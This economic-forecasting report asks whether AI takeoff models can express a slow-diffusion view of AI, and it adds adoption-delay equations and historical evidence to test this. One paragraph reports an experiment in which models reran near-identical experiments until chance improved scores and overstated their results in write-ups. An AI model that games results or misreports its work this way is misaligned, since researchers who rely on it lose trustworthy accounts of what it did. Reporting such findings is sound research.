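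METR's assessment surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated in November that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, equivalent to about 80% of METR's increase. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They then kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7 speed-up. In those runs, the median date for AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff was February 2027. The forecast moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because this implied a slower rise than in most of the matching runs.

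Lifland and colleagues also extended the recent rise in research taste in a straight line, with no further acceleration from automation, and still got such AI by the end of 2027. To get a slow result from this approach, a user therefore has to do more than stop the feedback from growing. The user must also assume either that the present pace will fall or that replacing researchers requires much more progress than Lifland and colleagues think. Fishing out and a strong compute bottleneck could slow the pace. The second assumption concerns how far AI still is from doing research by itself.

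### Can AI do the research alone?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing method. Post-training refines a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. Each model received 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a recent technique that human researchers had developed and neither model had seen.

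On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups overstated how successful and original the results were. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorised the human technique, but they still had difficulty carrying it out and failed to match it.

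This is evidence that the research tasks AI can't do create a strong bottleneck. If people must choose the ideas and check every claim, their time limits the pace. But the experiment covers a single technique, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than models from a year ago would have. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

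The failure is compatible with METR's result, because AI can speed researchers up a great deal without replacing them. Davidson's formula implies that AI must do between about 54% and 90% of research tasks to make research labour ten times as productive. The remaining tasks could include the ones that Sol and Fable 5 got wrong. A slow run can no longer start with AI barely helping AI research, but it can start with AI greatly speeding up researchers if the last tasks prove very hard to automate.

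### Narayanan and Kapoor on self-improvement

Some of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about self-improvement translates directly into these settings. They and the *AI 2027* team both predict that bottlenecks will prevent a dramatic speed-up of AI research before strong AGI. This is a claim about ρ and about how many research tasks AI can do. Neither group said how large a speed-up would be dramatic. Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. If she is right, the shared prediction was too cautious, at least by Anthropic's definition.

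In GATE, a user can represent Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about the search for new paradigms by raising φ or lowering the ceiling on software efficiency. The evidence from Anthropic is barely relevant to these doubts, since a laboratory can make fast progress within a paradigm that later stops producing gains.

Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that a lack of real-world data would limit automated research is harder to translate into parameter settings. Forethought replies that software progress consists of getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, so an explosion needn't rely on ever more data. It adds that AI could design better learning algorithms inside a data centre and check them on the real tasks it has access to. This is a good reply if the problem is the amount of data, but a weaker one if AI needs data that exists only after organisations have used it, such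 as a record of how a hospital's staff respond to an AI system's warnings. Lowering λ/φ could represent a fixed shortage, but on Narayanan and Kapoor's account the shortage should ease as adoption spreads.

Narayanan makes an exception for a discontinuity caused by self-improvement. No parameter setting corresponds to this exception, because it concerns when the "normal technology" framework stops applying. But it makes the feedback settings matter more to the slow-diffusion view than that view's emphasis on adoption suggests. AI can speed up research considerably without causing a lasting explosion if λ/φ is well below 1 or ρ is around −0.5. If λ/φ is above 1 and ρ is near 0, the discontinuity could arrive while most organisations are still working out how to use the previous generation of AI.

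## Adding an adoption delay that the models leave out

If AI research speeds up as much as the faster settings allow, AI could be able to do most work within a few years. The slow-diffusion view holds that organisations would still take decades to hand the work over. Neither takeoff model can show this delay, but adding it takes only one more equation, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

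### Letting adoption chase ability

Call the automatable share f and the adopted share a. The simplest rule is that organisations close a fixed fraction of the gap between the two each year:

da/dt = (f − a) ÷ τ

The left side is the yearly rise in the adopted share, and τ (tau), measured in years, sets the pace of adoption. If f stopped rising, half of the gap would close in about 0.7 × τ years, or about 14 years for a τ of 20. A τ close to zero brings back the original models.

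To use the equation in GATE, a modeller would substitute a for f in the production function and leave the AI training equations unchanged. GATE's planner would anticipate the delay and presumably invest less, so f might rise more slowly too. The following example, constructed for this reference, ignores that effect and takes f as given.

Suppose f, the share of tasks AI can do, rises in a straight line from 20% to 100% in five years, AI does 5% of tasks at the start, and τ is 20 years. The adopted share is then about 18% in year 5, when AI can do every task. It passes 50% in year 15 and 90% in year 47, so adoption takes longer than most careers.

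This run still misses the adoption target. The automatable share passes 50% just before the end of year 2, so the lag at that mark is 13 years rather than the required 20. With the same rise in f, a τ of about 31 would meet the target.

Modellers could choose other rules. With a fixed lag, the adopted share is whatever the automatable share was L years earlier. With an S-curve, adoption starts slowly because there are few users to learn from, speeds up, and slows again as the last holdouts join:

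da/dt = r × a × (1 − a)

Here r sets the pace of adoption, and the ceiling is 100%. The economist Zvi Griliches used such curves in 1957 to describe how farmers in the American Midwest took up hybrid corn.

If the automatable share rises steadily for much longer than τ, the choice between chasing and a fixed lag hardly matters, because a chasing share ends up trailing by τ years. The choice matters a lot when ability rises faster than organisations can follow, because a fixed lag postpones the takeoff in the economy but leaves it as fast as it was in the laboratory. If adoption passes 50% in year 15 of the example under all three rules, it reaches 90% in year 47 when it chases ability, in year 26 on an S-curve, and before year 18 with a fixed lag.

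### Slow adoption with fast growth

The bottleneck formula used for GATE gives the growth that AI adds to output, now with a in place of f:

growth from AI = k × (yearly rise in a) ÷ (1 − a)

If people can move between tasks and capital stays fixed, k is 1.65 at GATE's default ρ of −0.65 and 0.78 at the strongest bottleneck, a ρ of −5. In the first 15 years of the example, the share of tasks that people still do falls from 95% to 50%. Output rises to 2.9 times its original level at the default ρ, or about 7% a year, and to 1.65 times at a ρ of −5, or about 3% a year.

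These figures exclude growth from all other sources. Adding the usual 3% gives about 10% and 6% a year, both above the 5% ceiling. A long delay alone therefore does not guarantee normal growth. Even if AI needs 15 years to take over half of all tasks, nearly twice as many people will by then be working on each remaining task.

Once AI can do everything, it takes over a constant fraction, 1/τ, of people's remaining tasks each year under the chasing equation. Growth from AI then settles at k ÷ τ. The table shows how long τ must be to keep that contribution to two percentage points a year, roughly what the 5% ceiling leaves for AI.

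| ρ | Growth from AI with τ = 20 | τ that keeps it to 2% | Year in which adoption passes 50% with that τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65 (GATE's default) | 8.3% | 83 years | 55 |
| −1.2 (lowest estimate that *GATE* uses) | 6.0% | 60 years | 41 |
| −5 (strongest setting) | 3.9% | 39 years | 27 |

A slow run therefore needs a much longer delay than in the worked case, a strong bottleneck, or some of both. The other adoption rules make a slow run harder to produce. At the default ρ, as adoption passes 50% in year 15, AI adds about 8% a year under the chasing rule, 16% under the S-curve and over 50% under the fixed lag.

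The formula overstates growth by assuming unlimited AI labour on every task AI takes over. It also holds capital fixed, which understates growth. If capital grew in proportion to output, the 7% would become about 11% and the 3% about 5%. GATE's other extreme, in which nobody changes tasks, would cut the two figures to about 4% and 0.6%, but is hard to defend over several decades.

A fixed lag also exposes a weakness in the targets, which a run can meet even if the economy changes abruptly. Suppose AI's abilities take off between 2028 and 2033 and the economy follows exactly 20 years later. The run passes because growth stays normal until after 2045 and the adopted share trails by the required 20 years. But the whole takeoff then reaches the economy in five years, between 2048 and 2053.

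### Growth models with weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026) get slow growth without any adoption delay. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, they model an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in producing both goods and ideas. They call tasks "weak links" because the scarcest ones limit output. Their main setting for substitution between tasks corresponds to a ρ of about −2.3, which makes bottlenecks much stronger than GATE's default does. In one exercise, machines become infinitely productive at cognitive tasks that make up a third of GDP, and GDP rises by only 18%.

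Jones and Tonetti also run the model forward with two sets of numbers. In the first, machines keep improving relative to people at the rate they have across US private business, about 3.6 percentage points a year. Growth accelerates for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti call the paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

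The first run stays under the 5% ceiling and the second exceeds it by 2030. In both, firms automate a task as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply. But past adoption delays probably still affect the first run through its data. Jones and Tonetti set the pace of automation using the share of tasks that machines had actually taken over, which they estimate was 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so whatever slowed adoption in those years also slows automation in the forecast. On these figures, the share of tasks left to people shrank by about 1.7% a year, compared with 5% a year in the worked case once AI can do everything.

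The historical estimates are fragile because Jones and Tonetti got them by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. If automation went half as fast as the tool reported, their lower bound on machines' yearly advantage falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between the two groups largely to weak links. The pace of automation matters too. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, discusses a version of the fast scenario in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. Its author expects growth of at least 30% by then because they think automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

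Other models allow for explosive growth despite weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become infinite in finite time if automation advances fast enough. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu counted slow automation among the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth. They still thought it was unlikely to prevent such growth, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. The chasing equation always leaves some tasks with people, so a modeller who uses it rules out the final burst of growth by assumption, perhaps unintentionally.

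### Estimating the delay from history

Electric motors are the precedent that Narayanan and Kapoor's readers will know best. They supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories around 1900, according to figures from the economic historian Paul David in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, and about 78% in 1929, according to Devine (1983). If motors could have driven every factory machine from 1900 on, these figures imply a τ of about 20 years.

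Devine dates the first use of a motor in a factory to about 1884, and counting from then raises τ to about 30. Neither value fits the whole period, since the share barely changed for the first 16 years. Early motors may not have been good enough for most factories, in which case f was low, or adoption may have followed something like an S-curve. The share of motors also overstates how far factories had changed. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the surge in US manufacturing productivity to after the First World War, when manufacturers built a new kind of factory around electric power.

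*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) provides a larger set of precedents. It covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and finds that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. However, 45 years would be the wrong value for τ, because the lag runs from the invention of a production method to its first adoption in a country, as the 2008 version of the paper explains. It leaves out how long the method then takes to spread.

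*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extends the work to 31 technologies. The average lag is 41 years, but the lag is 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. This kind of lag must be very short for AI, but it concerns access rather than use.

Fink and colleagues separately measure how intensively countries use a technology once they have it. Developing countries use the technologies in the data about half as intensively as advanced countries do. Among technologies invented before 1990, newer ones reached countries sooner after invention, but this gap in use did not shrink. Mobile networks are an exception, and developing countries now use 4G more intensively than advanced countries do.

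A further result resembles the chasing equation more closely. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrink by about 4% a year, which corresponds to a τ of about 25 years. Because the gap is between countries, this supports the form of the equation more than the value of τ. The gap closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones, which would favour a shorter delay for AI. Comin and colleagues also find that technologies do not follow an S-curve when the measure includes intensity of use. The adopted share includes intensity, so the familiar S-curves, which count only users, may be a poor guide to it.

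### The cost of fitting AI to a workplace

Some of the delay comes from cost. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarises the computer vision study behind Acemoglu's 23% figure. The researchers identified 414 tasks that image-recognition systems could take over in some way, asked people who do them how accurate a system would have to be, and compared the cost of building one with the wages it would save.

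In their example, a small bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each, who spend about 6% of their time checking food quality. A vision system could save the bakery about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to adapt the system to the job. The same system might pay for itself in an industrial bakery. Across the economy, only 23% of the pay for vision work went to tasks worth automating.

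A modeller could account for this by replacing f, the level that adoption approaches, with the share of tasks that firms would profit from automating. If that share stayed at 23%, adoption would never pass 23%, however small τ was. The share would rise as systems became cheaper, but slowly. Brookings finds that costs have to fall exponentially for it to rise linearly. In the FTM, however, Davidson's definition of "readily" already requires automation to be profitable, so lengthening τ to cover these costs would count them twice.

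The barrier could also fall quickly. In the study, automation would make economic sense for up to 88% of the work, measured by pay, if one provider sold the same system to a whole industry at competitive prices. Language models are closer to that case than the study's image systems because one general model serves many trades, and AI that writes software should make adapting it cheaper. The 23% is therefore probably too low for present AI, but small firms still face a version of the bakery's problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of workers worldwide, often lack the expertise and computing infrastructure they need, and that integration can be too expensive for them.

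### What recent data can and cannot settle

Adoption has been fast where the work suits AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, software developers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of release. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) cites a Gallup finding that AI use at work nearly doubled in two years. An S-curve starting at 5% adoption and growing at that pace would pass 50% in less than nine years.

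But the number of users is a poor measure of how many tasks people use AI for, and early growth can slow. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that generative AI's effects on productivity and employment are modest in surveys and administrative data compared with those in experiments. It suggests that firms first need to reorganise production and make other investments, and describes adoption so far as gradual and unequal.

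Even perfect data on use would not determine τ, because the estimate also depends on how much AI can do. Suppose the adopted share rises from near zero by one percentage point a year. Then τ is about 20 years if AI can already do 20% of tasks, and about 50 years if it can do half. People who think AI is already very capable must therefore accept a long delay or expect adoption to speed up a great deal.

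They could also conclude that they have overestimated AI. In February 2026, Epoch AI noted that models had matched experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks, while the economic effects remained muted. Epoch AI attributed this gap to the benchmark's tidy, self-contained tasks. When one of its researchers gave AI agents three pieces of his own work, none of the results was good enough to use. On that reading, much of the apparent adoption delay reflects a lower f.

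### Whether AI shortens its own delay

The analysis so far treats τ as a constant. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts, explains why it might not be. Unlike an electric motor, advanced AI might adapt to an organisation, learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems. Davidson's model has no adoption stage, so the review overstates when it says that the model formalises this intuition, with partial automation speeding up later adoption.

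A modeller could add the effect by making τ depend on f. Suppose τ falls from 20 years to 5 as the share of tasks AI can do rises from 20% to 100%, with the rest of the example unchanged. AI then does half of all tasks before year 7 and 90% before year 15. At the default ρ, AI adds about 33% a year to output from year 5 on, which is explosive growth by Potlogea and Ho's definition. Whether AI can help organisations adopt it therefore matters far more than whether the initial delay is 20 years or 30.

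Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea, writing in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "diffusion barriers won't be overcome through capability improvement". They give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. The obstacle there is an institution that has failed to reform itself, and a better engineer would not remove it. OpenAI now sends engineers to help customers such as John Deere use its systems, which Narayanan and Kapoor also take as a sign of hard work ahead. But AI may learn to do what those engineers do, so the argument is stronger for laws, liability and agreement between organisations than for technical integration.

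The barriers are highest in safety-critical work. Doctors who use AI remain subject to malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation. Yet the available estimate for medicine is shorter than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI systems that match doctors' diagnoses in research settings often need three to five more years for approval, integration and training before wide deployment. Wide use may only begin at that point, and matching doctors in a study is easier than matching them in a hospital. Still, approval and training alone can't easily explain a delay of several decades.

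Giving safety-critical tasks a longer delay than other tasks shows how much they can affect growth. Suppose 30% of tasks are safety-critical with a τ of 40, the rest have a τ of 10, and f rises as before. By year 15, AI does 73% of the ordinary work and 31% of the critical work, or about 61% of the total. At the default ρ, output has grown by nearly 10% a year, so slow adoption in places like hospitals and courts hasn't kept growth normal. By year 50, safety-critical tasks make up nearly all the work people still do, and growth from AI is falling towards 4% a year.

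### A short delay in the laboratory and a long one outside

AI companies can use their own systems long before a hospital can, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that they already do so on a large scale. A modeller can allow for this difference in timing by using two copies of the chasing equation, one for AI research and one for the rest of the economy.

Suppose τ is one year in the laboratories and 31 years everywhere else. In both, adoption again starts at 5% and f rises from 20% to 100% in five years. In year 8, AI does 99% of the tasks in AI research and 21% of those elsewhere. Because research drives capability, capability can advance quickly while most offices have changed only a little.

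Output growth looks fairly normal at first. During the five years in which AI becomes able to do everything, AI adds about 3% a year to output at the default ρ and about 1.4% at a ρ of −5. After that, its contribution rises to about 5% and 2.5% a year, respectively. Keeping growth ordinary for decades would again require a longer delay or a stronger bottleneck.

The laboratories would also need investors willing to pay for new chips years before sales arrive. Companies might keep their best systems for their own research, which would lengthen the delay for everyone else. *GATE* lists such decisions to withhold or hurry deployment among the things a single-planner model cannot capture.

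Davidson's own expectations fit this model with two delays, but with a much shorter delay outside the laboratory. He expects deployment to take about ten years, which implies a τ of less than four years. Setting τ to 31 years combines a view of capabilities similar to his with an economy much closer to the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept only the economic half. They argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the bottlenecks to both building and deploying powerful AI lie partly outside the technology, so AI could not remove them by improving its own design. A run in which laboratories automate their research within eight years includes the development they most doubt, even if that automation has little effect on GDP.

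Such a run would do little to reassure people who worry about the dangers of AI. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. His example is someone who uses AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The attacker could do this before hospitals and law firms had reorganised to use AI.

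## Checking whether a slow run expresses the slow-diffusion view

Getting slow growth from a takeoff model meets only one of the targets. Very different settings can produce the same growth curve, and some of them describe worlds unlike the one Narayanan and Kapoor forecast.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a takeoff model fitted to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the field has no models with validated parameters that connect technical capability to changes in society. Two models come fairly close. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) suggests an extension in which a country that imports AI closes a fraction of its gap to the frontier each year. This is the chasing equation again, with a speed that depends on trade and on how well the country can absorb new technology.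 *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to a model of the climate and the economy, and calibrates one scenario to an "ICT-like" prospect, named after information and communications technology. Neither tries to reproduce Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, so the three runs below are original to this report.

### Three runs with almost the same growth

All three runs use GATE's production formula and assume unlimited AI labour on every task AI takes over. In each, AI adds about two percentage points to annual output growth, the most the 5% growth ceiling allows. The delay run takes five years to reach that rate.

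| | High training requirement | Severe bottleneck | Adoption delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main settings | Requirement of 10^41, widest gap, default ρ | ρ of −5, nobody changes tasks | τ of 60 years, ρ of −1.2 |
| Tasks AI can do after 5 years | Under 20% | 58% | 100% |
| Tasks AI can do after 20 years | 29% | 96% | 100% |
| Tasks AI does after 20 years | 29% | 96% | 29% |
| Output added by AI in 20 years | 49% | 49% | 43% |
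| Pay | Rises with output | Collapses for most people, soars for a few | Rises with output |

The first two runs start with machines doing 10% of tasks, as in GATE, and the third starts with AI doing 5%, as in the earlier worked example.

In the high-requirement run, AI stays weak. Organisations use it as soon as it can do a task, so the adopted share of tasks never falls below the automatable share. Investors have little reason to spend heavily, because most of the benefit is generations away. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this run, since they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly.

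In the bottleneck run, AI quickly learns to do most tasks and takes them over immediately, but output barely responds because the remaining tasks limit it. Investment is hard to justify until full automation is close. *GATE* does not calculate wages, but they follow from its production formula if employers pay people what their work adds to output. Workers whose tasks AI has taken over compete with nearly free AI labour and cannot move to other tasks, so their pay falls almost to zero. After 20 years, only one worker in 22 still has a task that AI can't do, and that worker earns about 30 times as much as before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay at work, many of them supervising AI, so they would reject this run too.

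In the delay run, people keep their jobs while AI becomes able to replace them. Because they can change tasks, their pay rises with output. Investors can still expect a large reward but have to wait for it. The run's awkward feature is a cost gap that lasts for decades. After 20 years, people still do 71% of tasks, all of which AI could do for the price of the computing power. A new company built around AI could undercut its older competitors, which would tend to shorten the delay. The run therefore requires that laws, liability or a lack of trust hold back new companies too.

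Narayanan and Kapoor would find the delay run the closest to their view, but they would not accept AI that can do everything after five years. They would find the run more acceptable if AI's abilities rose to 80% of tasks in five years and stayed there for the next 15. In that version, AI does 24% of tasks after 20 years and adds about 1.5% a year to output once its abilities level off. The delay still causes most of the slowness, so the result doesn't depend on whether AI can do the last fifth of tasks.

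### What had happened by late 2026

A user can't distinguish the three runs by world growth. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.5% in 2025, 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, as reported by 后 (2026) in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*. AI was plainly not adding two percentage points to growth yet, so a user would have to start the first two runs later than 2025. The delay run fits a little better because AI adds less than one point a year in the run's first two years. The IMF credited AI investment with raising demand and said it remained to be seen whether productivity would follow.

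Capability is a better test. Even with GATE's highest training requirement and widest gap, the high-requirement run works only if effective compute grows by about 0.16 OOMs a year, or 44%. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the writer Scott Alexander's review of earlier forecasts, which put progress in algorithms alone at 200% a year. That is nearly 0.5 OOMs a year, three times what the run allows for algorithms, chips and spending together. The run therefore needs effective compute to grow more slowly than the record shows, which the slow-diffusion view doesn't require.

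Nobody has measured the automatable share, and *GATE* describes the share's starting value of 10% as a latent variable, inferred partly from the fraction of world output spent on computing. Someone could therefore defend the slow run by arguing that AI has improved only on tasks that matter little to the economy. But in that case AI's usefulness lags, and a user should change the rule that converts compute into automation instead of slowing the growth of compute.

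The bottleneck run fits the growth of capability well but fits employment poorly. If it had started in 2025, AI would be doing about a third of all tasks by the end of 2026, and roughly a quarter of workers would have lost nearly all their pay. Surveys and administrative data show nothing like this. In the delay run, AI does only about 6% of tasks by then, which is much easier to reconcile with the small share of work hours in which people were using generative AI. The delay run passes this check, though two years of data could not distinguish a τ of 60 from a τ of 30.

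Forecasters who expected fast capability progress have a mixed record, though a better one than the models' growth figures. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025, well below the 85% that *AI 2027* had predicted, but the length of coding tasks that AI could do was growing about as fast as the scenario required. Alexander's review found that Davidson and Cotra had predicted spending and the price of computation fairly well but had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. At least one input to the FTM was therefore too slow. In contrast, GATE's default growth of 23% in 2027 is almost seven times the IMF's forecast for that year.

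### Twenty-five trillion dollars

GATE's most visible error is its estimate of optimal AI investment. Potlogea and Ho report that on the default settings, the optimal investment in 2025 is about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Turning on the R&D wedge and investor uncertainty together lowers the share to about 15%, still more than $16 trillion.

Actual spending was far lower. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that capital spending by nine large cloud companies will reach $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025. That implies about $465 billion in 2025, so GATE's default was more than 50 times too high and the version with two additions was about 35 times too high. The comparison is rough because the nine companies also buy things unrelated to AI and others invest in AI too, but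 neither problem could account for a factor of 35.

GATE starts from a realistic level of spending on computing, $200 billion a year, based on what the major AI companies spent in 2024, but the planner immediately raises spending far above that level. Long-range estimates for the real world are far lower than the planner's choice. *Global AI infrastructure spending could top $31T, PwC estimates* (Ruberry, 2026) gives a total for all the years to 2050 that is only about a quarter larger than GATE's spending in 2025 alone. A Brookings paper, reported in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), has US spending averaging 3.63% of GDP from 2025 to 2032 in its central case.

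Potlogea and Ho say it is not entirely clear to them why the gap is so large. They consider several explanations:

- AI companies may capture only a small part of the benefits of their research, though the R&D wedge barely changes investment in 2025.
- Investors may doubt how much AI will be able to do. This makes a substantial difference in the model, though far too small a one.
- Investors may expect regulation to block adoption, or governments to tax unusually high returns.
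- Nobody knows what it will cost to automate some tasks, especially physical ones that need robots.
- Investors may dislike unknown odds, assume that the future will resemble the past, or copy each other.
- GATE may be wrong in important ways that investors can see.

They conclude that the result should move people at least somewhat towards thinking that the world invests too little in AI. They reason that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and that fully automated AI could capture much of that. But the mismatch is at least as good a reason to doubt the planner, who is certain of getting this money and gets it without delay.

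An adoption delay would lower the planner's investment. If a fixed yearly benefit phases in according to the chasing equation, its present value is 1 ÷ (1 + discount rate × τ) of what it would be with immediate adoption. At GATE's discount rate of 5%, a τ of 20 years halves the value and a τ of 60 years cuts it to a quarter. If investment fell in proportion, the planner would still spend more than ten times too much, so slow diffusion is at best part of the explanation.

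Spending has also risen quickly. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the high-requirement and bottleneck runs, in which AI offers investors little for decades. It fits the delay run better, but it is evidence only of what investors believe. The IMF lists a reassessment of AI's profitability among the risks to the world economy.

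### A cap on training and a rule for hospitals

Another way to tell the runs apart is to simulate government policies in them. One policy could cap the size of training runs so strictly that AI's abilities stop improving. On the slow-diffusion view, existing systems should still bring years of change after the cap. Another policy could let training continue but forbid hospitals to use AI without supervision. On the same view, this should slow adoption in hospitals at once and have little immediate effect elsewhere.

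*GATE* says users can simulate caps on large training runs. In the high-requirement and bottleneck runs, AI already does every task it can, so a cap immediately ends its contribution to growth, apart from any gains from cheaper chips. In the delay run, organisations are still catching up with what AI can do. If the cap takes effect when AI can do 60% of tasks, the adopted share rises from 6% to 15% over the next ten years, compared with 20% without a cap, and AI adds 12% to output instead of 21%.

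The delay run's answer is more believable. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* considers how the spread of current capabilities alone might affect society over three to five years, and many organisations have even more catching up to do. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, says many applied systems still rely on decades-old statistical tools. A cap on the largest new models would hardly affect an organisation that still uses those tools.

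The hospital rule is harder to represent in GATE, which places all tasks on a single line from easiest to hardest to automate and has no separate category for hospitals. If hospital work made up 5% of tasks, a user could stop automation at 95%, but that would exclude the hardest 5% of tasks, whether or not they were hospital work. In the bottleneck run, AI doesn't reach 95% until year 19, so a rule passed in year 1 would have no effect for 18 years except through the planner's expectations. The delay would be even longer in the high-requirement run. Raising the training requirement instead would delay AI outside hospitals too.

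If the model has an adoption delay, the modeller can give hospitals their own chasing equation and stop adoption there. AI's abilities keep improving, other organisations carry on as before, and total output after 20 years is about 2% lower than it would have been. This is too strict because it treats the rule as a ban, when supervised use would still be legal. A better version would let AI do part of the hospital's work and keep supervision as a human task.

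The delay run gets both interventions right partly because someone added the equation that lets it do so. The result is still informative, because a question about hospitals immediately shows that the other two runs lack something, which growth figures could never have shown. In a related suggestion, Golub's review recommends studying how taxes and subsidies on investment would change GATE's results, and he expects they could have large effects on timelines.

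### Evidence or convenience

Each value also needs support apart from the result it produces. The high-requirement run uses the top of two ranges at once. The requirement of 10^41 comes from a range that *GATE* takes from Cotra's estimates, but nothing supports effective compute growing at 0.16 OOMs a year. The bottleneck run needs a ρ about four times as negative as the lowest estimate that *GATE* uses, and workers who never change tasks.

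The delay run does better, but it only partly passes. Its ρ of −1.2 is at the edge of the published estimates. There is historical evidence for a delay, but not for one of 60 years. The figures for electric motors in factories imply a τ of 20 to 30, and with a τ of 25, AI would eventually add nearly 5% a year to output, more than twice what the growth ceiling allows.

A user can replace some of the delay with slower progress in AI. Suppose τ is 30 years, ρ is still −1.2 and AI's abilities rise from 20% of tasks by three percentage points a year, reaching 100% in about 27 years. The adopted share then passes 50% about 22 years after the automatable share does, which meets the adoption target. AI adds 40% to output in the first 20 years, and world growth reaches nearly 6% in year 20, missing the growth target by less than one percentage point. This run is more defensible than any of the three,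 but it requires AI's abilities to spread across tasks much more slowly than the recent growth of effective compute suggests, unless the gap is far wider than Davidson thinks plausible.

Fast runs should be checked in the same way, and GATE's default also has weaknesses. The default gap fraction makes automation begin at about the effective compute that current trends would reach in a decade. *GATE* describes its evidence for this value as weak, and part of that evidence is Davidson's prediction of substantial automation within the decade. Both models also take their training requirement from Cotra. Their agreement that automation is near is therefore much weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell complains that the shape of the automation curve also has little justification.

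The default run may also be physically difficult. Subtracting the allowance for longer thinking from the training requirement leaves 10^34 effective operations. Even with software at its default ceiling throughout, that would take 10^30 real operations. *GATE* cites research by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph which found that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations, but its equations don't include this limit.

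Fast runs that rely on AI improving itself also need evidence for that assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calculates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Its tentative estimate from existing data is below that threshold, although it describes the uncertainty as vast.

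Fast runs also leave τ at zero, which the record of electricity, computers and hospital software supports even less than it supports 60.

| Run | Fits the record to late 2026? | Responds correctly to the interventions? | Are the values plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High training requirement | No. Algorithms alone improved about three times as fast as the run allows all effective compute to grow | No. A cap ends AI's contribution at once, and a hospital rule has no effect for decades | No. Two settings are at the top of their ranges, and the growth of compute is far too slow |
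| Severe bottleneck | Fits capability, but not jobs, adoption or investment | No. A cap ends AI's contribution at once, and a hospital rule has no effect for 18 years | No. ρ is far below the estimates, and nobody changes tasks |
| Adoption delay | Yes, but the record is too short to test the length of the delay | Yes, if hospitals have their own adoption equation | Partly. History supports a delay of 20 to 30 years better than one of 60 |

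## Claims that no setting can express, and what that shows

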